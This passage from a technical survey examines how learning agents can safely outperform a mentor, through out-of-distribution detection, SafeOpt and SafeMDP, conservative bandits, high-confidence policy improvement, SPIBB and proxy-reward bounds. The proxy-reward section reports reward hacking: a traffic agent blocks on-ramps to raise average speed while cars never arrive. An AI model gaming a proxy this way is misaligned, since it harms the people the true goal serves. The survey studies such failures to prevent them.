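The theorem assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar, or *out-of-distribution*, states. They call this a major open problem. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes between flagging a familiar case and missing an unfamiliar one. For this agent, a false alarm leads to an extra query, but a miss removes the limit on how much harm a mistake can do.

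Even a few missed errors could greatly increase the risk. In the one-dimensional example, the agent's 32 errors add a total risk of about 0.032 if L = 1. If the check missed 1% of these errors and those were fatal, they would add an expected 0.32 deaths, ten times as much.

Researchers often measure detectors by their *AUROC*, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar case a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Results depend heavily on how different the unfamiliar cases are. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), a detector called ReAct scored about 0.95 on images quite unlike those its network had learned to classify, but only about 0.73 on images that resembled them. Unfamiliar cases that resemble familiar ones are the dangerous ones for an agent that applies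 advice about one state to similar states.

A detector with a good AUROC can still make many errors. *GAFD-CC* (2025) introduced a detector that improved on earlier ones in a standard image test. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted about 40% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 67% for an earlier method. An agent whose detector had this error rate would act without help in about two out of five unfamiliar states.

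Detectors may do much worse outside image recognition. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on programs that predict the properties of materials. Distance-based methods, which are the closest to what Plaut and colleagues' agent needs, did best. Even with the best distance method for each task, the average AUROC was only 0.553. The detectors achieved at most 37% of the possible improvement over withholding predictions at random.

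Reinforcement learning adds the difficulty that the agent's own actions affect what it sees next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated moon landing with nine kinds of disturbance. Several reliably detected disturbed sensor readings and sudden changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responded to actions were much harder to detect. These harder cases are a particular problem for local generalization, because a state may look familiar even though following the mentor's old advice there no longer has the same effect. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the state contains everything relevant.

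Detecting unfamiliar states is only one way to decide when to ask. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should act for itself and when it should hand over to an expert, including some based on detectors. The agents had mastered their training tasks without an expert and then faced unfamiliar tasks with one available. Across 19 simulated environments, no method consistently did best, and all of them performed substantially worse than near-optimal policies trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present. These results suggest that current methods still fall short of what the theorem requires. They don't contradict the theorem, because the agents could not learn from the expert in advance and the experiment did not assume perfect distances.

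Ebtekar and Cohen's agent doesn't have to measure distances, but it needs a prior over every computable world instead.

### Choosing what counts as similar

The distance between two situations depends on how the designer encodes them as numbers. Suppose the risk of cancer rose abruptly for any spot larger than 3 mm. The advice for a 3 mm spot might then be dangerous for a 3.1 mm one, and no finite L would work if size were encoded as a single number. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, for example by adding a second number that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 100 for larger ones.

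The agent doesn't need to see the encoding, as long as a suitable one exists and the agent's detector measures distance in it. Plaut and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar states should be easier than constructing a full encoding. But the detector still has to flag the 3.1 mm spot as unfamiliar, and somebody or something must have taught it that the difference matters.

Adding numbers to the encoding makes it easier to separate situations that only look alike, but it also raises the dimension, which increases the number of queries. In the table, going from one number to two raises the queries from 32,000 to 100,000. Leaving out numbers saves queries but may give a safe situation the same encoding as a dangerous one. Changing the scale doesn't help either. Multiplying every distance by ten divides L by ten, which improves the regret bound, but it also multiplies Dⁿ in the query bound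 by 10ⁿ.

The designer therefore needs to know in advance which differences could be dangerous. This is a weaker requirement than knowing which actions are safe, and a mentor may be able to help. But if nobody knows about the jump at 3 mm, the agent will treat the larger spot as familiar and won't ask for help.

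## Can an agent extend the safe region through its own measurements?

The agents in the previous section reuse their mentor's answers without measuring how close they are to danger. An agent that can measure this needs its mentor only to supply a safe place to start. It can then explore outwards from there and may reach good actions that the mentor never took.

### Moving outwards from a safe start

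Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm of this kind called SafeOpt. The agent chooses repeatedly from a finite set of options, such as electrode settings for stimulating an injured spinal cord. Each option x has an unknown score f(x), which measures both how good the option is and whether it is safe. It is safe if f(x) is at least h, a known threshold. The agent starts with at least one safe option. It also knows the score's Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which the score can change with distance d. Once it has measured f(x), it can certify every option x′ for which

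f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose the options are points on a line, the threshold is 0 and L = 2. The agent starts at point 0 and measures a safety of 0.6. Safety can't fall below 0 within a distance of 0.3, so the agent can move to 0.3. If it measures 0.4 there, it can extend the safe region by another 0.2, to 0.5. The table continues the example, assuming safety keeps falling at the same rate and so reaches 0 at 0.9.

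| Position | Measured safety | Safe region extends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.267 | 0.633 |
| 0.633 | 0.178 | 0.722 |

Each measurement moves the agent a third of the remaining distance to 0.9, so it approaches the edge without crossing it. After ten measurements, the safe region extends to 0.884.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt fits a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every option. The agent uses the estimate minus the margin of error to certify options as safe. It then measures the most uncertain option among those that might be the best and those that might extend the safe region. Measuring at the edge of that region is worthwhile even when the scores there are low. In simulations, a variant that always chose the most promising safe option did worse on average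 because it sometimes neglected the edge and got stuck.

### The best reachable option

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never chooses an unsafe option and eventually identifies an option that scores within ε of the best *reachable* one. An option is reachable if a chain of safe options leads to it and the agent can certify each option in the chain from earlier ones, despite a measurement error of up to ε. In the example, with an error of 0.05, the agent is sure to reach 0.825 but may get no closer to 0.9.

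The agent may never find the best option overall. Suppose the options between 0.9 and 1.1 are unsafe and the best option is at 1.3. The agent can't jump the gap, because a reading high enough to certify 1.3 as safe would also certify the unsafe options in between. In two or more dimensions, there may be a safe way round. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, an algorithm with no safety limits had negative regret relative to the best safely reachable option, because it found better options beyond unsafe ones.

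The theorem also requires very wide margins of error. At the hundredth measurement with δ = 0.01, its formula gives an interval of more than 480 standard deviations on each side, even if the measurements could carry only one nat of information about f. An agent with such margins would hardly extend its safe region, so experimenters use much narrower ones and give up the formal guarantee.

### Being able to return

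SafeOpt can try any certified option directly, but a robot has to travel to a new state and may be unable to leave it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore extended the method to agents that move between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the safe region only if it meets three conditions:

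1. Measurements in the existing region show that the state is safe.
2. The agent can step into the state from the existing region.
3. The agent can get back to the existing region by passing only through safe states.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on terrain data from Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the map included a crater that it could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version without the third condition soon reached a state with no safe next move. Another version checked for a way back but ignored slopes, so it treated every state as reachable and crossed the crater's rim.

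The rover used margins of only 1.4 standard deviations. If its model was right, a move that barely passed the test still had about an 8% chance of being steeper than the 25-degree threshold, though that threshold left some room for error.

The return condition keeps the agent out of traps, but it also rules out irreversible improvements. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent would enter neither world. It would stay out of Heaven even if a measurement showed that Heaven was safe, because it could not return.

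SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and is unsure only about safety. When transitions are random, the agent also needs assurance that the path to a state is safe, so *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) checks that the agent can both reach a new state and return from it safely.

Another difficulty is computing time. Doubling the number of measurements makes each update of a Gaussian process about eight times slower. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update regardless of the number of measurements. Their agent first explores until it knows the safety of its region accurately enough, then maximizes reward within that region. In tests on artificial grids and Martian terrain, it found nearly three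 times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, in a fraction of the time and without entering an unsafe state.

The simpler method averages measurements within a radius λ, which can introduce an error of up to Lλ. With L = 2 and λ = 0.05, the margin of error never falls below 0.1, however many measurements the agent takes. A smaller radius reduces this error but leaves fewer measurements to average, so the agent must collect more.

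### Falling back on the mentor

A mentor can also supply a safe policy to fall back on. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious but mediocre policy, such as one learned in a simulator. Danger is measured as a number, and its expected discounted total in each episode must stay within a limit.

Before each action, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the mentor's policy. If this estimate plus the cost so far is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it hands control to the mentor's policy. With a budget of 1 and a cost of 0.3 so far, the agent could take an action with an estimated future cost of 0.5 but not one with 0.8.

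The agent plans its actions in a learned simulation, which ends whenever the mentor's policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would get from there. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid hand-overs when it can safely do better than the mentor.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound its total regret against the best policy within the budget, so it can outperform a mediocre mentor. In standard simulated tests, the agent was safer and earned more reward than competing methods. They tested it on a real robot as well.

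These results depend on resets and on knowing how quickly costs, rewards and the effects of actions can change. The budget also limits only expected cost, so it does not rule out catastrophe. If entering a trap has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, the agent may accept roughly a 1% chance of entering the trap in each episode. Without resets, an agent that took this risk 1,000 times would have about a 0.004% chance of surviving.

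### Abstaining instead of asking

Liaw and Plaut's agent, introduced in the first section, has no mentor and either abstains or commits to its ready-made policy. Abstaining reveals nothing, so the agent learns about committing only by committing. Its inputs, the situations it meets, are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

Liaw and Plaut's second impossibility proof shows why caution is necessary. Suppose committing gives a reward of 1 − Ld, where d is the input's distance from a familiar point, and very distant inputs are common enough that the average d is infinite. Any algorithm that always commits on the first step then has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms fail in this way because they begin by trying every action once.

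Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets up a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius of ln T for a run of T steps. It divides the region into small cubes with side length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. The agent always abstains outside the region, and commits inside it unless its past rewards in the same cube show that committing there is harmful.

For a million steps in one dimension, the radius is 13.8 and there are about 2,800 cubes, each 0.01 wide. Unlike SafeOpt, which tries an option only after it has evidence that the option is safe, this agent keeps trying an option until it has evidence of harm. This is tolerable because the loss from a single mistake inside the region is at most about 13.8L.

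The expected regret against the better choice for each input is at most of the order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(distance ≥ ln T)

Here σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers mistakes inside the region, and the second covers good opportunities the agent misses outside it. Both grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the guarantee can take a long time to become useful. In one dimension, even if L + σ² and the hidden constant were 1, the first term would exceed T until T reached about 24 million.

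The agent did better than this in simulations of up to 500,000 steps. When distant inputs were common and committing to them was harmful, a standard algorithm had enormous losses, while the cautious agent learned where to commit. When the ready-made policy works everywhere, the agent's caution loses reward. With the same distribution of inputs, about 5% fall outside the trusted region at 500,000 steps, and the agent gives up a reward of 1 each time.

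The agent can only use its ready-made policy or decline to use it, so it can outperform that policy only by declining. Its trusted region depends on its planned lifetime, not on what it finds. Making that lifetime ten times longer adds only 2.3 to the radius. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one cube could justify extending the region around that cube, which would make the method more like SafeOpt.

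They also acknowledge that every error in their model becomes tolerable if T is large enough. The loss from a trap, however, grows with T.

### Safe regions from demonstrations

An agent may also be able to infer a safe region from several mentors' behavior. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies mentors who pursue different goals but obey the same unknown safety limits, like drivers who take different routes under the same traffic rules.

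They describe each policy π by a list of features f(π), such as its expected discounted time spent speeding or close to other cars. They assume that each safety limit caps some weighted sum of these features. If two policies are within the limits, any mixture of them is too. The agent can therefore safely use any policy whose features are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones:

f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ)

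The weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. These averages form the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

In the four-action example, let the features be the shares of time spent on A, B, C and D. With only the usual mentor, the hull is a single point, so the agent has to play B exactly 10% of the time. Suppose a second safe mentor plays B 80% of the time and A otherwise, earning 0.74 per step. The agent can now play B anywhere from 10% to 80% of the time. It can't go higher because there might be a hidden limit of 80%, for example if B wears out a machine. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

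If the reward is also a weighted sum of these features, the agent can't beat the best demonstration. Its expected reward G is then the same weighted average of the mentors' rewards, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

G(π) = λ₁G(π₁) + … + λₖG(πₖ) ≤ max G(πᵢ)

The agent in the example therefore earns at most 0.74. The grid experiments matched this prediction. An idealized imitator that remembered every demonstration and picked the best one for each new goal did exactly as well as Lindner and colleagues' agent, as long as the effects of actions stayed the same. When the researchers changed those effects, the imitator broke the safety limits, while the agent planned a new policy within them.

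An agent can beat the best demonstration only if the reward depends on something that the safety features leave out. Suppose the designer knows that safety depends only on whether an action leads into the trap. This single feature is 0 for both mentors and for every policy that avoids D, so the safe set includes the policy of always playing C. But the agent can make use of this only if it already knows that C's feature is 0, and in the original example it can't tell C from D.

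In a driving simulation, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns at a junction, and the agent was then rewarded for going straight. It performed well and safely, and much better than the imitator. It could do so because the inferred limits did not restrict the direction of travel. A hull that included direction would have excluded going straight, because none of the demonstrations went straight.

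Other methods use what the mentor avoids as evidence of what is unsafe. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the agent knows the mentor's objective. If an available route would have served that objective better and the mentor didn't take it, the agent infers that the route was unsafe. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, similarly forbid highly rewarding behaviour that the mentor passed up. They warn that this approach tends to forbid everything the mentor didn't do, so they use demonstrations of varied tasks to narrow the restrictions.

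With a mediocre mentor, the inference can be badly wrong. The four-action mentor passes up C, which has the highest reward, so the agent would conclude that C is dangerous. The mentor also avoids D, but D gives no reward, so avoiding it is not evidence of danger.

### Does danger give warning?

Agents that expand a safe region through their own measurements rely on the assumption that safety changes gradually. Turchetta and colleagues say that safe exploration is impossible without some such prior knowledge, for example when safety can change abruptly.

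Suppose that safety in the one-dimensional example is 0.6 everywhere up to position 0.35 and then drops to −1. The agent measures 0.6 at its starting point and again at position 0.3. With L = 2, it then certifies every position up to 0.6 and enters the unsafe region beyond 0.35. More data from the safe side would not help, because safety is constant there. Murali and colleagues argue that L is relatively intuitive to estimate from data, but measured slopes give only a lower bound on L, so they can't rule out a steeper slope ahead.

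A designer can choose a larger L, but this slows the agent down. If safety falls from 0.6 to −1 between 0.35 and 0.4, the steepest slope is 32. With L = 32, each reading of 0.6 extends the region by less than 0.02, and the agent needs 19 measurements instead of two to reach 0.35. If the drop is vertical, no finite L is large enough, as with the 3 mm spot in the previous section.

Some methods don't need L. Sui and colleagues note that SafeOpt can rely on the Gaussian process's margins of error alone. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also uses the process directly, which avoids an extra setting that is critical to earlier methods. But a Gaussian process has its own assumptions about how quickly safety can change. For the Mars rover, Turchetta and colleagues had to tune these assumptions to get both safety and satisfactory exploration.

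The agent also needs a measurement that changes before a disaster. A slope gauge can show a rover that a hill is getting steeper, but a record of whether the rover has crashed changes only after the crash. Reward may also give no warning. In the four-action example, it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.0 before the agent enters the trap.

C and D were originally just labels, with no defined distance from the familiar actions, so the agent could learn nothing about them by measuring A and B. Suppose instead that the actions are settings on a dial, with A at 0 and B at 0.3, and that the agent has a gauge with the readings in the table. The settings 0.5 and 0.95 are untried, and the agent doesn't know which is C. It plays B once and reads 0.4, which certifies every setting up to 0.5 as safe. It then tries 0.5, receives a reward of 1.0 and repeats that action. Over 1,000 steps it earns 999.8, compared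 with the mentor's 530, and never enters the trap.

If the untried settings were at 0.7 and 0.95, the agent could certify neither and would keep playing B, for a total of about 800. In both cases it safely outperforms the mentor, provided that L is correct. The agent can use a reading of 0.4 at B to rule out D being at 0.5 only if safety can't fall faster than 2 per unit of distance. If safety can fall faster, the untried setting at 0.5 may be D, and the agent will play it.

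## How much improvement can be promised over an acceptable baseline policy?

An agent with no way to detect danger in advance may still have a mentor whose policy earns an acceptable reward. It can treat that reward as a minimum, experiment only in ways that don't take it below that minimum, and keep any improvement it finds. Papers on this approach usually call the mentor's policy the *baseline*.

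### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. They model this as a multi-armed bandit with K untested actions and one baseline action, whose average reward is μ₀. The average rewards of the actions chosen so far must add up to at least

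(1 − α)μ₀t

at every step t, where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company can afford to lose.

The agent's *budget* is the amount by which its total reward exceeds this minimum. Suppose μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The minimum rises by 0.45 per step, so each baseline step adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial that returns 0 reduces the budget by 0.45, so it takes nine baseline steps to offset one such trial. The number of baseline steps needed per failed trial is (1 − α)/α, regardless of μ₀. With α = 0.01 it is 99, and with α = 0 the agent can never build up enough budget to try an action that might be worse than the baseline.

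An obvious plan is to play the baseline until the budget covers the worst total loss of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and then run that algorithm. Wu and colleagues found a better one, Conservative UCB, which alternates between saving and experimenting. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for the average reward of each action.
2. It selects the action whose interval has the highest upper end.
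3. It calculates what the budget would be after this action if every action's average reward were at the lower end of its interval.
4. It takes the action if this budget is not negative. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never falls below the minimum, and its regret against the optimum after n steps is at most of the order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and the second is the price of the minimum. In the website example, 1/(αμ₀) is 20. Saving first and experimenting later *multiplies* the regret by a factor of about this size, while Conservative UCB only *adds* a cost that hardly grows with n. Its average reward therefore approaches that of the best action, however mediocre the baseline is.

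No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, if n is large enough, any algorithm that respects the minimum faces some problem where its expected regret is at least K/(51.5αμ₀) or √(Kn)/7.2, whichever is larger. This bound holds even if the minimum applies only at the last step. When an adversary chooses the rewards, the extra regret of their method grows with 1/(αμ₀)², which is 400 in the example, and they don't know whether this is avoidable.

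In simulations, the baseline was worth 0.5, one action was worth 0.6 and three were worth 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as an algorithm with no minimum, and having to learn the baseline's reward made little difference. A rival algorithm had lower regret but fell below the minimum in the early rounds.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to actions described by features, where the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Each trial then gives the agent information about every action with similar features, so it can learn more from the same budget. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) covers several kinds of bandit in one framework and is intended for use in health care and investment.

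### When an experiment changes the state

In a bandit, the agent can always rebuild its budget by returning to the baseline, but in a Markov decision process, an experiment may leave it in a state where the baseline itself does badly. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that playing the baseline there may not rebuild the budget. If the baseline usually earns 0.5 but earns only 0.4 in the new state, each baseline step lowers the budget by 0.05 when α = 0.1. Before experimenting, the agent therefore has to allow for the reward it could lose while getting back to states where the baseline does well.

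The minimum is also harder to define. If the agent had to match the baseline's actual rewards, even the optimal policy could fail through bad luck, and an allowance for luck would have to grow in proportion to √t. Garcelon and colleagues therefore compare expected rewards, and require the sequence of policies the agent has used to have an expected total of at least 1 − α times the baseline's from the same starting state. Their algorithm computes an optimistic policy, runs it if the estimated total stays above the minimum, and otherwise runs the baseline. It learns about the environment in both cases.

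For tasks that restart after every H steps, *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) describes an earlier algorithm whose regret over M episodes is of the order

√(H³SAM) + H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀))

up to logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Δ₀ is the baseline's shortfall from the optimum, and κ is the loss that the designer tolerates. The price of the minimum is again a fixed addition, and it is small when the baseline is nearly optimal.

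The same paper notes that this earlier work limits only the cumulative loss. Suppose each episode is the treatment of one patient. With α = 0.1, the agent may treat nine patients in the usual way and then give the tenth a treatment that does no good. A limit on the loss in each episode also protects the tenth patient.

### Testing a new policy on old records

An agent can also look for improvements without experimenting, by studying records of what the mentor did. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum performance ρ and an error probability δ. The probability that it returns a policy with performance below ρ is at most δ. If no policy passes, the algorithm reports "No Solution Found" and the mentor's policy stays in use.

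To estimate how a new policy would perform, the algorithm weights each recorded run by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the mentor's. In the four-action example, the policy "always B" gives every recorded B a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and every recorded A a weight of 0. About ten of 100 recorded steps are Bs with a reward of 0.8, so the weighted average is 10 × 10 × 0.8/100 = 0.8, which matches the reward for always choosing B.

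How much improvement the agent can certify depends on the length of the record. The weighted rewards have a standard deviation of 2.4, so at 95% confidence a typical record needs about the following number of steps:

| Certified reward per step for "always B" | Recorded steps needed for the test |
|---|---|
| 0.53 (the mentor's level) | 210 |
| 0.70 | 1,600 |
| 0.79 | 156,000 |

These figures treat each step as a separate run and use a normal approximation. Longer runs require much more data, because the weights multiply. If a run has five steps, only one in 100,000 consists entirely of Bs, and its weight is 100,000. The policy "always C" has a weight of 0 on every recorded run, so its estimated reward is 0 and the algorithm never proposes it.

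Testing many policies on the same recorded runs would increase the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the runs to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. They compute the lower limit on its performance in three ways. The most cautious uses an inequality that holds for any distribution of non-negative returns. The other two, a t-test and a resampling method, need less data but can exceed the allowed error rate.

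In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the most cautious version needed 900 runs to find an improvement. A refinement that kept candidate policies closer to the original needed 400, and the resampling method could certify an improvement with as few as 50. The error rate stayed below 0.6% in Mountain Car, a small grid task and a digital marketing task, although the researchers had allowed 5%.

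The guarantee weakens if the agent uses the algorithm repeatedly. The original paper gave an upper limit of 2δ on the probability of accepting at least one bad policy, however many rounds there were. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ for k rounds. With δ = 5%, the limit is 50% after ten rounds and reaches 100% after 20, when it no longer provides any guarantee.

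### Copying the mentor where records are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, check how much data the agent has on each action instead of testing a whole policy. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the records for each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the agent copies the mentor's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those with enough records.

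Suppose a record of 1,000 steps contains 900 As and 100 Bs. With N = 50, both actions have enough records, so the agent always plays B and earns 0.8. With N = 200, B has too few records, so the agent has to copy the mentor's 10% for B. It plays A the other 90% of the time and earns 0.53, the same as the mentor. In both cases it never plays C or D, because the mentor never does.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the mentor's, where

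ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ)) − estimated gain

and V is the largest possible value. This margin is usually enormous. Their first test was a grid with 25 states and four actions, where γ = 0.95 and no policy's value can exceed 1. With N = 20 and δ = 5%, the first term is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every action that the agent doesn't copy.

The experimental evidence is much stronger than the bound. In the grid, the mentor's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of records for each setting and measured the average and the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning from records improved on the mentor on average, but some of its policies were disastrous even with large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the records. SPIBB stayed above the mentor's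 level in the worst 1% of cases, apart from slight failures with low thresholds and very few records. In a helicopter simulation, an ordinary deep learning method did worse than the mentor, while SPIBB did better on average and, with N of at least 8, in the worst 10% of runs too.

How much this caution helps depends on how good the mentor is. In randomly generated environments with a poor mentor, SPIBB was too conservative when there were few records, and ordinary learning was safer and more successful. With a very good mentor, SPIBB was the only method that remained safe in the worst 1% of cases.

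Later work has tried to make SPIBB less conservative. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a limit that allows larger changes where the data are better, and reports gains in both safety and average performance. In *More for Less* (2023), Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues aim for stronger performance guarantees from less data. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers agents that must estimate the mentor's policy from the records. In that setting, SPIBB usually performed about as well as the mentor. The softer version did better on average, but its weaker results were slightly below the mentor's.

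Another variant lets the agent reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but not increase it. If the mentor plays D by mistake once in 1,000 steps, the original algorithm may have to copy the mistake, while this variant can drop it. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) points out that the variant performed better in the original tests but has no proof of safety.

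### When the reward is only a proxy

All these guarantees assume that the reward measures what people want. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study agents that see only a proxy for the true reward. In one of their simulations, the goal is short journeys and the proxy is average traffic speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But an agent that maximized average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars stuck behind them never arrived.

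Laidlaw and colleagues measure the quality of a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward, over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. This correlation gives a lower bound on the true improvement. Let b be the discounted share of time that the base policy spends on each combination of state and action, and let p be the same for the new policy. Let Z be the true reward and Y the proxy, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under b. Then Y − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under b, so

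Σ p(Y − rZ) = Σ (p − b)(Y − rZ)

= Σ [√b (Y − rZ)] × [(p − b)/√b]

≤ √((1 − r²)χ²)

where χ² = Σ (p − b)²/b is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The left-hand side is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, both in standard deviations. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r)(proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

In the four-action example, suppose the proxy is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. The true reward also depends on conditions that vary randomly from step to step and that nobody can influence, so its correlation with the proxy is only 0.8. The policy "always B" has χ² = 0.9²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1 = 9 and raises the proxy by 0.27, or three standard deviations. The true gain is therefore at least (3 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = 1.5 standard deviations of the true reward. The guaranteed gain falls to 1.0 if the correlation is 0.6, and to 0.46 if it is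 0.3.

The bound is much less useful for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If the agent spends all its time on something the mentor does once in 10,000 steps, χ² is 9,999. With r = 0.8, the proxy would have to rise by more than 60 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any gain in true reward. For C, χ² is infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any r below 1 there are problems where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet the bound never rises above zero. In those problems, maximizing the bound prevents the agent from doing worse than the base policy but doesn't guarantee that it will do better.

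The KL penalties that developers use for language models compare the two policies' actions, while this χ² compares how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changed the distribution of actions but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee a true improvement in general. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because its actions don't lead to further states.

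They compared the penalties in five simulations. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
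| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The χ² penalty beat the base policy every time, but the figures are favourable because they show the best result from a range of penalty strengths. A designer who can't observe the true reward can't select the strength that way. The agent also had to estimate χ² with a neural network in every task except the language model one, where the "true" reward was the output of a larger reward model.

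### Why no budget pays for a trap

Suppose Conservative UCB uses the four-action mentor as its baseline, with α = 0.1. Each mentor step adds 0.053 to the budget, so nine of these steps allow one trial. An untried action's confidence interval has no upper limit, so the agent tries each of A, B, C and D before repeating any, and plays D by step 40 at the latest. The algorithm allows 0.477 for a failed trial, which covers the loss from one bad step, but the trap causes the same loss at every later step.

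A bigger budget only delays the moment when the total falls below the minimum. If the agent plays B for 1,000 steps before it enters the trap, it has earned 800, and its total stays above the minimum for another 677 steps. If its life ends before then, it ends in the trap despite having met the requirement at every step.

Liaw and Plaut observe that methods with a safe fallback generally avoid this problem by assuming that the harm from any single step is bounded and that the fallback meets the requirement by a known margin. In conservative bandits that margin is αμ₀, so the extra regret grows as the margin shrinks. Liaw and Plaut's own abstaining agent assumes that rewards change gradually instead of assuming a bound on harm.

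| Method | What keeps the loss within limits |
|---|---|
| Conservative bandits (Wu and colleagues) | Average rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a trial affects only its own step |
| Conservative exploration (Garcelon and colleagues) | Every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, or each episode restarts |
| High-confidence improvement (Thomas and colleagues) | Runs have a maximum length and returns have known limits, and future runs follow the same rules as recorded ones |
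| SPIBB (Laroche and colleagues) | Rewards have known limits, and the agent has enough records of every action it doesn't copy |
| Correlated proxies (Laidlaw and colleagues) | The agent does only what the base policy sometimes does, and the designer knows r |

Learning from records avoids dangerous experiments, but the records may be too short to reveal a rare danger. Suppose B is fatal once in every 1,000 plays. The mentor, who plays it 10% of the time, has about a 10% chance of dying within 1,000 steps. A record with 50 plays of B contains no death 95% of the time. SPIBB with N = 50 would then play B at every step, which raises the chance of death within 1,000 steps to 63%. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 plays of B without a death.

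## Can an agent surpass a mentor that intervenes or scores instead of demonstrating?

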